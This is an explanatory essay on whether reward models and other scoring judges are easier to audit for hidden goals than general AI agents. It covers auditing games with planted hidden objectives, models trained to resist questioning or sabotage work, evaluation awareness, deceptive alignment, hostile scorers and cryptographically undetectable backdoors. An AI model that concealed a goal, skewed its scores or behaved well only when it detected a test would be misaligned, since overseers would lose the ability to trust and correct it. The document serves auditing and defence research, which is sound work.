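# Whether a narrow scoring model is easier to audit than a general AI agent

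## Scoring models, general agents and what an audit must show

A judge is an AI model that evaluates the output of another AI model. Developers use judges to train chatbots, compare systems on benchmarks, filter data and monitor AI agents. Human raters once did most of this work, but a single training run can produce more answers than any team of people could read. Human raters still supply many of the examples that judges learn from.

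A model that learns from a judge's scores can pick up the judge's flaws, so somebody has to check the judge. The flaw at issue here is a hidden goal, meaning an unintended objective that systematically shapes a model's outputs but is not apparent from its ordinary outputs. A judge with a hidden goal might favour answers that promote one company's products, by a margin too small for anyone to notice in a single score.

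According to one argument, this check is easier for a scoring model than for a general agent. A scoring model only rates its input, by giving a number or choosing between two candidates. A general agent takes open-ended instructions, writes text, uses tools and acts over many steps. Because a scoring model does much less, an audit should come closer to examining all of it. Judging this argument requires knowing how people build scoring models and what audits of general models have achieved so far.

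### How a reward model is made

The most common scoring model is the reward model. Developers train it on preference comparisons and then use its scores to train another model.

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, which splits text into small pieces called tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers that passes through dozens of layers. The last layer uses the final list to predict the next token, giving one value for every entry in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, engineers replace that layer with one that returns a single number. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights, the word-predicting layer is a grid of roughly 128,000 by 8,192 weights, or about a billion in all. Its replacement has 8,192 weights, which form a vector called the reward direction. The score is the dot product of this vector and the final list of numbers.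 The rest of the network, more than 98% of the original weights, is kept as the starting point for further training.

The training data are pairs. A person, or another AI model, reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. To learn from such marks the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

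P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and the Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the rater preferred answer A, and the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.3. The gap is 1.2, the rule assigns the rater's choice a probability of 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss, and it corrects most strongly for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

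This loss depends only on the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a single score means little and an auditor has to compare scores. The loss also contains no definition of quality. Rewarding any property, such as length or a confident tone, will lower the loss if that property separates preferred from rejected answers in the data. A model trained against the scores can then exploit these shortcuts, raising its scores while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

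### The range of judges

Reward models are one of several kinds of judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents a language-model judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the set of samples to be evaluated. C is the context, which can include instructions, criteria and worked examples. R is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale. The judge gives a single sample an absolute score, compares two samples, and ranks three or more. The underlying model can be general-purpose or fine-tuned for judging.

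Their definition assumes a model that writes its output token by token, so software often has to extract the score from the text. A reward model returns its score directly. A linear probe is simpler still, since it is a single weight vector applied to another model's internal state.

| Judge | What goes in | What comes out | What it is built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Another model's internal numbers at one layer | One number | A single weight vector, fitted to labelled examples; the other model does the reading |
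| Scalar reward model | A prompt and an answer | One number | A language model with a new last layer, trained on preference pairs |
| Prompted assistant that writes a verdict | Criteria, a prompt, one or more answers | A short text with a score or a choice | A general assistant with its weights unchanged |
| Reasoning judge | The same | Long written reasoning, then a score or a choice | A general reasoning model, sometimes with extra training in judging |
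| Judge with tools | The same, plus whatever it looks up or runs | A verdict and a trail of actions | A general agent |

The linear probe and the reward model are scoring models in the strict sense. A prompted assistant becomes one if software restricts its reply to a single digit or letter, though its internals stay the same. The judge with tools is a general agent, so arguments about narrow scorers don't apply to it.

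### What an interpretability audit adds

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Much of this work is behavioural, meaning that auditors give the model inputs and examine its outputs. Such tests can reveal misbehaviour but cannot rule it out, because a hidden goal may affect the model's behaviour only on inputs that nobody tried, and a good answer can have a bad cause. An interpretability audit also examines the model's internal workings to find out what drives its outputs.

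An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at some layer for a given input. In Llama 3.3 70B, each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, and few of them mean anything on their own. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that represent a recognisable property of the input, such as "this text is in French". They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and labels it.

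Neither step is reliable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dictionaries have gaps that are hard to predict and that the labelling is sometimes difficult. The paper's alternative uses two copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in English, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The descriptions are easy to read but include invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, they may name a king whom the text never mentions.

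An audit's achievement can be measured by its coverage, which is the share of the computation affecting a model's output that the audit has explained for a stated set of inputs. If an auditor runs a reward model on 10,000 answers from its normal workload and finds that a dozen well-understood features account for 85% of the variation in its scores, coverage is about 85% for those inputs. A hidden goal could lie in the remaining 15%, or it could be missing from the sample altogether because none of the answers triggered it. The 60 to 80% that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report instead measures how much of an activation survives translation into English, whether or not that part affects the output.

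### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known test of such methods on a general model is an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, a group largely from the AI company Anthropic. A red team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four blue teams who knew nothing about the objective tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The model was a chat assistant, not a reward model. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even where users would not want it.

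The red team trained this into the model in three stages, which *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) retraces. It first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour, for example, recipes with chocolate in them, country populations in brackets and film recommendations at the end of an answer. The red team then trained the model on responses that exploited the biases. It left five biases out of this stage, and the model exploited those as well, which is evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits. Finally, the red team trained the model to withstand questioning. One of the 52 biases already gave the model a motive for concealment, because the documents said that reward models give extremely low scores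 to any answer that admits to flaws from training.

Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. An auditor who notices that chocolate appears too often in the model's answers can search the data for chocolate and find documents that explain the whole scheme explicitly, but a model with a real hidden goal might have no such documents in its training data.

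AI agents have since played the same game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agents, so those rates may overstate their ability.

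Prompting extracted less information from the open replication, on Llama 3.3 70B, than from the original model. Having the original model write the user's next message revealed some information in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the replica. An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder did better. One of its features was active both when the replica quoted populations, added needless decimal places or recommended films, and on the documents that had taught it to do so. In Llama before this training, the same feature responds to chemistry and machine-learning text, so an auditor would have learned little from its label alone. The replication included no blind teams, and it is not known whether the feature would have led anyone to the goal.

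Newer tools make audits less dependent on training data. Agents given the English-language descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can solve the original game without that data. *Diff Mining* (2026) recovers individual planted biases, and their common theme, by comparing the words a model predicts before and after fine-tuning.

AuditBench is a broader test, and its results are less encouraging for interpretability. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess to it. An investigating agent made ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools all used a second model to generate many varied prompts, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little. The weak results may be partly due to the investigator,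 a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that often failed to use a tool or to separate signal from noise in the tool's output.

AuditBench's three best tools can't be used on a reward model, because they have the target continue a text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer that the auditor began. A reward model does none of these things, and it has no word predictions to compare before and after training. An auditor can still search its training data, study its activations, and run simple behavioural tests, changing one thing about an answer to see whether the score moves. This kind of test takes little effort and is easy to repeat. But an auditor can't interview a reward model, and so must rely more on interpretability, which has had mixed results on general models.

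Winning an auditing game also requires far less than high coverage. A team wins by naming one planted objective, which it can do while leaving nearly everything else in the model unexplained.

### Auditing agents that suspect a test

An agent's wide range of possible behaviour makes it harder to audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a light version of Anthropic's release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from some 700 starting instructions. Using these transcripts, a human researcher identified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own reports and averages exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging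 obscured it. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and they did most of their damage in Anthropic's internal work, a setting the auditors knew to test.

An agent that can tell it is being tested is harder to audit. This ability is called evaluation awareness, or test awareness, and it can show in the model's written reasoning or only in its activations. It undermines behavioural evidence because a model with a hidden goal could behave well whenever it detects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

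The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the institute's work. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Auditors also can't rely on the written reasoning to contain all of a model's thinking. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

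Anthropic has looked for test awareness inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and an AI judge then rates how far the model internally represents the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results: 43% of transcripts reached the threshold for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The 43% is therefore a reason to trust the audit less, but it doesn't show how much less. Because the rating comes from an AI judge, even the audit of an agent depends partly on trusting a judge.

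### The argument in five steps

The case for scoring models is that a narrow job makes most of these difficulties smaller. It runs as follows.

1. A scoring model offers fewer places for a hidden goal. It writes no text, calls no tools and carries no plan from one step to the next, so a goal can show itself only as a distortion of the scores.
2. It has one output number. Whatever happens inside the network matters only if it moves that number, which gives the auditor a single place from which to trace causes backwards. A single number also carries little information, which limits the harm it can do.
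3. Its inputs are fixed. It receives one kind of material in one format, so the auditor can sample its input distribution, meaning the range of inputs it receives and how often each kind occurs, and can make a test look just like ordinary use.
4. Its task is bounded. Grading calls for less than acting does, so the auditor knows roughly what computation to expect and can treat anything further as suspect.
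5. Therefore an audit of a scoring model can reach more complete coverage than an audit of a general agent.

The argument concludes only that a scoring model is easier to audit than an agent. It holds even if scoring models are hard to audit, provided the same effort explains a larger share of a scoring model than of an agent. The premises that a reward model writes nothing and returns one number describe its design, but the premises that its inputs stay fixed and its task stays bounded depend on how developers use it. A reward model that grades the work of agents may receive almost anything an agent can produce.

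The main objection to the claim that judges are easier to audit than agents is that most judges start as general assistants, or as the base models those assistants were built on, and keep much of what those models contain. A judge with a narrow output may therefore have a network that is as hard to audit as any agent's.

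## What a hidden goal could be in a model that only gives scores

A chat assistant with a hidden goal can lie, leave things out or misuse a tool, but a scoring model can only skew its scores. Its hidden goal therefore has to be defined in terms of those scores. Only the differences between scores matter, so the definition starts with two answers to the same prompt.

Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores that the model gives to two answers, and let q(A) and q(B) be the scores that its developers would endorse if they could check both answers as carefully as they liked. The model's deviation on this pair is

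deviation(A, B) = (r(A) − r(B)) − (q(A) − q(B)).

If the developers would put A ahead by 0.5 and the model's scores put it ahead by 0.8, the deviation is 0.3 in A's favour. Developers can't know q for every pair, which is why they need the model, but they can estimate it for a sample.

A deviation is a bias if some property of the answers predicts it, for instance if longer answers tend to score too high. Otherwise it is random error, which roughly cancels out over many pairs. A scoring model has a goal if its deviations favour some result beyond the score, such as higher sales of one company's products, and keep favouring it when wording, format and other surface properties change. The goal is hidden if the developers didn't intend it and the scores on ordinary inputs don't reveal it.

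Many of a judge's mistakes on hard material probably come from plain error rather than a hidden goal. Research fellows at Anthropic split the errors of frontier reasoning models into a systematic part and an incoherent part, and found that the incoherent part increasingly dominated as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer. Incoherence is easy to see in a model that answers the same question differently each time. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so to detect incoherence an auditor would have to compare separately trained copies, or the model's scores for reworded versions of one answer.

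This definition doesn't require the network to contain anything like a plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) are stricter and call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* instead defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices, as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward, whether or not it contains a search process. A behavioural definition is more useful for scoring models, since skewed scores do the same damage whatever produces them. The internal structure still matters to an auditor,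 who needs to know whether to look for a stored rule or a search.

### Four test cases

A reward model might favour long answers because its raters tended to prefer them and length was easy to learn. If an auditor pads an answer with repetition, the score still rises. The padding achieves nothing for anybody, so this is a bias rather than a goal. A model trained to maximise the scores may become very wordy, but an auditor can find the cause by testing a few padded answers.

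A judge that favours its own model family is harder to classify. Suppose a judge built from one company's assistant gives higher scores to answers from that company's other models. This may only be a bias towards familiar phrasing. To find out, an auditor can have a different model reword all the answers, so that style no longer indicates who wrote them. If the advantage disappears, it came from the style. If it persists wherever there is still a clue to authorship, such as a model's name in the text, the deviations favour a specific result, that this family wins comparisons, and the judge has a goal. The judge can have this goal without planning, because once the network can recognise the author, "add 0.2 for this author" is as simple a rule as "add 0.2 for length".

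Suppose a scorer behaves normally except when a rare phrase appears, and then it gives the answer a top score. This is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The scorer could learn the same pattern by accident if the phrase happened to accompany good answers in the training data, and that would be an odd bias. But if somebody planted the phrase to get certain answers accepted, the scorer has a hidden goal, because the deviations serve a result beyond the score and ordinary inputs don't reveal them. The scorer itself only stores a rule, since the person who planted the phrase did the planning.

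Such rules can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, a study of text-writing models with planted triggers, researchers searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them. The model then looked safe, but the real trigger still worked. The planted behaviour was harder to remove from larger models.

The last case is a scorer that predicts how its scores will affect training and skews them to serve a hidden goal. It might rank labelled pairs accurately while developers are still adjusting its weights, so that they have no reason to change it, and then favour certain answers once its scores are used to train a new assistant. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of behaviour deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the training objective only as a means to some other objective.

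Of the four scorers, only this one needs to plan. The other three can use a rule that links a property of the text to a change in the score. This scorer may need to give the same answer different scores, depending on what each score would cause. The network therefore needs some representation of the training process, a prediction of how that process will respond to a score, and a preference among the outcomes. A stored rule can imitate part of this. If labelled pairs always differ visibly from live ones, the rule "score accurately unless the input looks live" would produce much the same scores without predicting anything. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell from scores alone whether a scorer plans.

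### What a scorer loses without tools or memory

Premise 1 of the argument for scoring models is that they offer fewer places for a hidden goal. A reward model runs once per answer, and nothing carries over to the next call. It can't look anything up, try an action to see what happens, or save notes for later calls. A multi-step plan needs at least one of these abilities.

The premise is correct as a claim about action. Until someone retrains it, a reward model is a fixed function from texts to numbers, so it can pursue a goal only through the scores it gives. Its auditor has to consider only which texts get which scores, and can repeat any observation exactly, whereas an agent's auditor has to consider long sequences of actions that could each be harmless alone.

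The effects of a goal can still build up over time. The scorer applies the same rule on every call, so a million scores can be biased in the same direction without any coordination between them. The scorer has no memory, but its past scores affect its later inputs, because they change the model in training and that model's new answers come back to be scored.

The post *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* describes an experiment on how far a model can advance a goal through scores alone. A weak language model wrote many solutions to each math problem, and a scorer picked the best one. With an honest but imperfect scorer, choosing from more solutions often raised the share of correct answers at first and then lowered it. This over-optimization doesn't require the scorer to have a goal, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the scorer happens to overrate.

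The experimenter then made the scorer hostile. Its score was

(1 − ε) × weak − ε × strong,

where "weak" is the imperfect scorer's rating, "strong" is the rating of a scorer built on a much better mathematical model, and ε is a small number. Suppose ε is 0.05. A correct solution has a weak rating of 0.80 and a strong rating of 0.90, and a wrong solution has 0.79 and 0.10. The combined scores are 0.715 and 0.746, so the wrong solution wins. An overseer who relies on the weak ratings sees a loss of only 0.01. In the experiment, correctness fell a long way before the weak ratings dropped.

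The hostile scorer is a fixed formula with no plan in it. It still needs knowledge, because it can score wrong solutions that look right above correct ones only if it can identify correct solutions better than its overseer can. The experiment is also artificial, as the post acknowledges. The hostility was in the formula from the start, and the scores were used to choose among finished answers rather than to train a model.

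### Whether one pass through a network can hold a strategy

A scorer that skews its scores to serve a hidden goal has to predict their consequences in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. The number of layers limits how many successive steps of reasoning fit in that pass. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, which run in a fixed order, so it can't complete a calculation in one pass if the calculation needs many more successive steps than that.

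Within this limit, a network can search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, which learns by trial and error. It searches through a tree of possible futures to estimate how much reward each available action will bring, and it outputs these estimates as scores. Its designers built in the search, but training can also produce something similar. Erik Jenner and colleagues report clear evidence that a chess-playing network learned to consider future moves when choosing its current one. GPT-6 Astra solves long competition problems without written working, which suggests that language models can also do a lot of reasoning internally.

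A scorer might also carry a strategy that it never worked out itself. Some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process, which helped them keep their backdoors. The backdoors remained harder to remove even after the researchers trained the models to stop writing out this reasoning. A scorer made from such a model could start out with the habits that the reasoning produced.

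It is less clear whether ordinary training would turn a scorer into a planner. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and they say the conditions that produce one are very poorly understood. In their view, networks that classify images are generally not optimizers, and a reward model has a similar job. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on how the model scores the current pair, not on any later effects of those scores. A model can lower this loss by using fixed rules to recognise good answers, without any planning.

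The same loss gives only weak protection against a planner that came from somewhere else. If a scorer cuts a correct gap from 1.2 to 1.1, the loss on that pair rises from 0.26 to 0.29. If it does this on one pair in a thousand, the average loss rises by about 0.00002, too little for anyone to notice.

Making a scorer robust could also push it towards planning. A model that trains against a scorer will find answers that the scorer overrates, including some unlike anything in the preference data. To stay accurate on all of them, the scorer might have to deliberate as a careful human would, working out what each answer would lead to. If so, it would contain the kind of search that could serve an unintended objective.

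That objective could fit the training data perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach red things instead, and nobody can tell until it encounters a blue door. Similarly, a scorer could learn to predict what raters will approve of instead of what is correct. The two objectives favor the same answer in every pair that the raters judged correctly, but differ when a wrong answer is convincing enough to fool them.

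### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There are mathematical results on what an auditor can hope to find in the scorer with a trigger phrase. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that can only approve or refuse loan applications. A dishonest firm could keep a secret key that lets it alter a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to know whether its classifier has such a backdoor.

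Under the paper's definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper's two main theorems differ in how much the auditor can see.

If an auditor can only give the model inputs and read its outputs, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that the auditor can't detect, assuming one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them. Without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. An auditor who could read the weights might notice that something had been added, but still couldn't find an input that triggers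 it. An auditor of a reward model therefore can't rule out a planted backdoor by editing answers and watching the score.

In the other theorem, the auditor sees everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The theorem covers two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that a group of fully connected points planted in a large random graph is hard to find. The dishonest firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Every input then has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer, and no efficient auditor can detect the tampering.

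These networks are far simpler than any reward model and output only a single bit, yet they can still hide a backdoor. The backdoor lies in the features beneath the final layer, so the firm can train that layer by any method the client chooses. A reward model's new last layer likewise sits on features that come largely from its base model. Finding nothing wrong with the reward direction or the preference data would therefore not rule out a problem in the rest of the network.

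The theorems show what a skilled and malicious trainer could do, but they don't imply that ordinary training would ever produce such a backdoor. The theorem about full access doesn't cover the large networks behind today's reward models, whose weights start random but are then trained at length. Undetectability also requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, so the backdoor matters only if someone with the key supplies them. A judge that favours its own model family does so on ordinary inputs, so the theorems don't show that this kind of goal could be hidden from an auditor.

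Developers could try to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, but the methods that Goldwasser and colleagues examine all have gaps:

- **Averaging over noise.** The developer adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. This removes any backdoor that relies on changes smaller than a chosen size, but an attacker who knows the size can use larger changes. For a text scorer, the nearest equivalent might be to average the scores of several paraphrases, which would fail if the trigger survived paraphrasing.
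- **Further training.** An attacker can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but standard training no longer changes its weights.
- **Proof of honest training.** The firm proves that it ran the agreed procedure with genuinely random numbers. This works if the client only rents computing power, but is much harder if the client also relies on the firm's expertise.

### Which functions can be defended

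The bank wants to know whether a model contains a backdoor at all. A developer might settle for the easier question of whether a particular input is triggering one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this easier question into a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a class of functions that return yes or no, and it has four steps.

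1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. Chance picks one input x* from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

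The defender sees the complete description of the function, and the attacker knows the defender's method. A class of functions is defendable to the extent that some method wins reliably against every attacker. The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose it, they could take any two functions that nearly agree and call either one the clean original, so no method would beat guessing.

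With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The best defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by ε, up to a maximum of one half.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because of how the defender checks for it. The defender collects a modest number of random inputs with the function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, most samples will miss it, so the new functions will behave like the clean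 one. If the class of functions is also simple, a modest sample is enough to learn from.

A linear probe on 8,192 activations, with a cut-off that turns its output into yes or no, has a VC dimension of about 8,192. If the backdoor affects at most one input in ten million, the voting method loses about 1.2% of the time. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a shorter account by ARC, the research group behind the paper, notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a network with 70 billion weights, the same guarantee would hold only for backdoors that affect at most about one input in 85 trillion. In practice, networks learn from far less data than such bounds suggest, so the real threshold is probably less extreme.

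ARC argues that more frequent backdoors are less of a concern because training would expose and remove them. The argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights. Preference datasets are far smaller than that. The scorers in the best-of-n experiment, for example, learned from about 15,000 pairs. A trigger that occurs in one answer in a million has about an 82% chance of never appearing in 100,000 pairs of answers. Such a trigger would be too rare for preference training to correct, and the theorem's guarantee wouldn't cover it because it would still occur far too often.

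Real defenders also have limited time. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask which classes a defender can protect efficiently.

| Class of yes/no functions | Can an efficient defender win? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, including weighted sums with a cut-off | Yes, by relearning and voting |
| Decision trees of moderate size, on uniformly random inputs | Yes, in the time it takes to run the tree once |
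| Shallow logical circuits | Left open in 2024 |
| Logical circuits of moderate size | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

The negative result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled to hide how they work without changing what they do. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than chance. Logical circuits can express essentially anything a neural network can, so the result rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction, but trained networks are already so hard to read that Christiano and colleagues consider a looser form of obfuscation a real possibility.

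The table gives "simpler is easier to audit" an exact meaning, which is that a model is easier to defend if it belongs to a class that is easy to learn or whose workings reveal a trigger. The linear probe meets this condition, but the guarantee doesn't cover the network that computes its inputs. These theorems concern yes/no functions, so they apply most directly to a judge that chooses between two answers. The paper also suggests a version of the game for functions that return numbers, in which the backdoored function must stay close to the clean one on average but differ by at least 1 on the trigger.

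The defence for decision trees is the closest to an interpretability audit. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. To change the answer for very few inputs, an attacker needs a branch that very few inputs reach, and such a branch has to be long. The defender therefore only counts the tests on the branch the input follows. This defence examines how the function reached its answer and requires no relearning.

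For more complicated functions, checking each component can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues describe two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input, the trigger. In the backdoored formula, every component receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight, so no component looks unusual. If the auditor rewrites the formula in a simpler equivalent form, one component is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. An auditor of a reward model could face the same difficulty if each feature looked ordinary and only their combination was unusual.

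The theorems and their defences fit a planted trigger better than a goal that a scorer acquires by itself. The conditions that set off an acquired goal depend on what the scorer has learned, not on chance. Relearning may not help, since training a fresh scorer in the same way could produce the same goal. ARC is more hopeful about using knowledge of how the model was trained. In the circuit result, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could spot the trigger easily. The developer of a reward model can usually keep every preference pair and every intermediate version, but may know little about how another company trained the base model.

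Every function in this game returns a single bit, which is less than any reward model returns. Yet some classes of functions are easy to defend and others are impossible to defend efficiently, so the narrow output can't explain the difference. A narrow output limits how a scorer can act on a hidden goal, but whether an auditor can find the goal depends on the network that computes the score.

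## Tracing one output number back through the network

The first half of premise 2 is that a single output number gives an auditor one place from which to trace causes backwards. The algebra of the last layer supports this well, but experiments on real reward models support it less, because the components that add most to a score are often not the ones that determine it.

### How a score splits into parts

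A language model keeps a running vector for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token, and every layer adds to it twice. The layer's attention block adds information from earlier tokens. Its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. No layer overwrites the vector, so the final vector h is a sum:

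h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here e is the embedding, n is the number of layers, and a₁ and m₁ are what the attention and MLP blocks of layer 1 add. A reward model takes h at the last token of the answer and computes the score as r = w · h + b, where w is the reward direction and b is a constant. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

r = w · e + (w · a₁ + w · m₁) + … + (w · aₙ + w · mₙ) + b

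Each term is one component's contribution to the score, measured in the same units as the score. Calculating these terms is a form of attribution. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for reward models built around this equation. A reward model with 32 layers has 64 blocks, so its score splits into 66 numbers, one for each block, one for the embedding and one for the constant.

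A rescaling step complicates the picture. Just before the dot product, most models divide the final vector by its own typical size. The split is exact only if the auditor holds that size at its original value, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, do when they split the outputs of a text-writing model in the same way. The rescaling matters more once an auditor starts removing components. Taking one out can shrink the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that in text-writing models this alone makes up for around 30% of what a removed attention head contributed. (An attention head is one of the units that work in parallel inside an attention block.)

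### One target instead of 128,000

A text-writing model allows the same split, but separately for every vocabulary entry. In Llama 3.3 70B, each component contributes to about 128,000 values for every token the model writes. An auditor has to choose which of these values to explain, and a hidden goal might affect a word the auditor didn't choose. A reward model outputs a single score, so the auditor doesn't have to make this choice. Nadaf lists this as one of several ways in which reward models are easier to interpret than text-writing models.

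An auditor can also trace a single number in a general model, as long as the model is doing a narrow job. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five general assistants of 7 to 27 billion weights, prompted to rate texts from 1 to 5. They traced the expected rating, which is the average of the five ratings weighted by the model's probabilities. If a model gives 4 and 5 a probability of one half each, its expected rating is 4.5.

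Researchers wrote pairs of prompts of equal length, one deserving a higher rating than the other, and ranked the connections between the network's components by how much each seemed to contribute to the difference in rating. To test the ranking, they ran the network with all its activations taken from one prompt, set the top-ranked connections to their values from the other, and measured how much of the difference came back. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, setting at most 200 connections this way recovered nearly all of the difference, while randomly chosen connections recovered almost none.

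The task of rating gives an auditor a single number to trace as much as the model's design does. But a reward model's score is its entire output, while tracing one number in an agent leaves the rest of what the agent writes and does unexamined.

A reward model also has no separate stage that converts its judgement into a requested format, so an auditor has one less source of error to check. Feldhus and colleagues found that the assistants form a judgement in their middle and late layers, and that separate components near the end convert it into the requested format. This conversion can distort the judgement. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked whether they were similar.

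Preference data also help by supplying pairs of answers to compare. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels the constant b and any contribution that is the same for both. An auditor can then subtract the contributions component by component to see which components favour the preferred answer.

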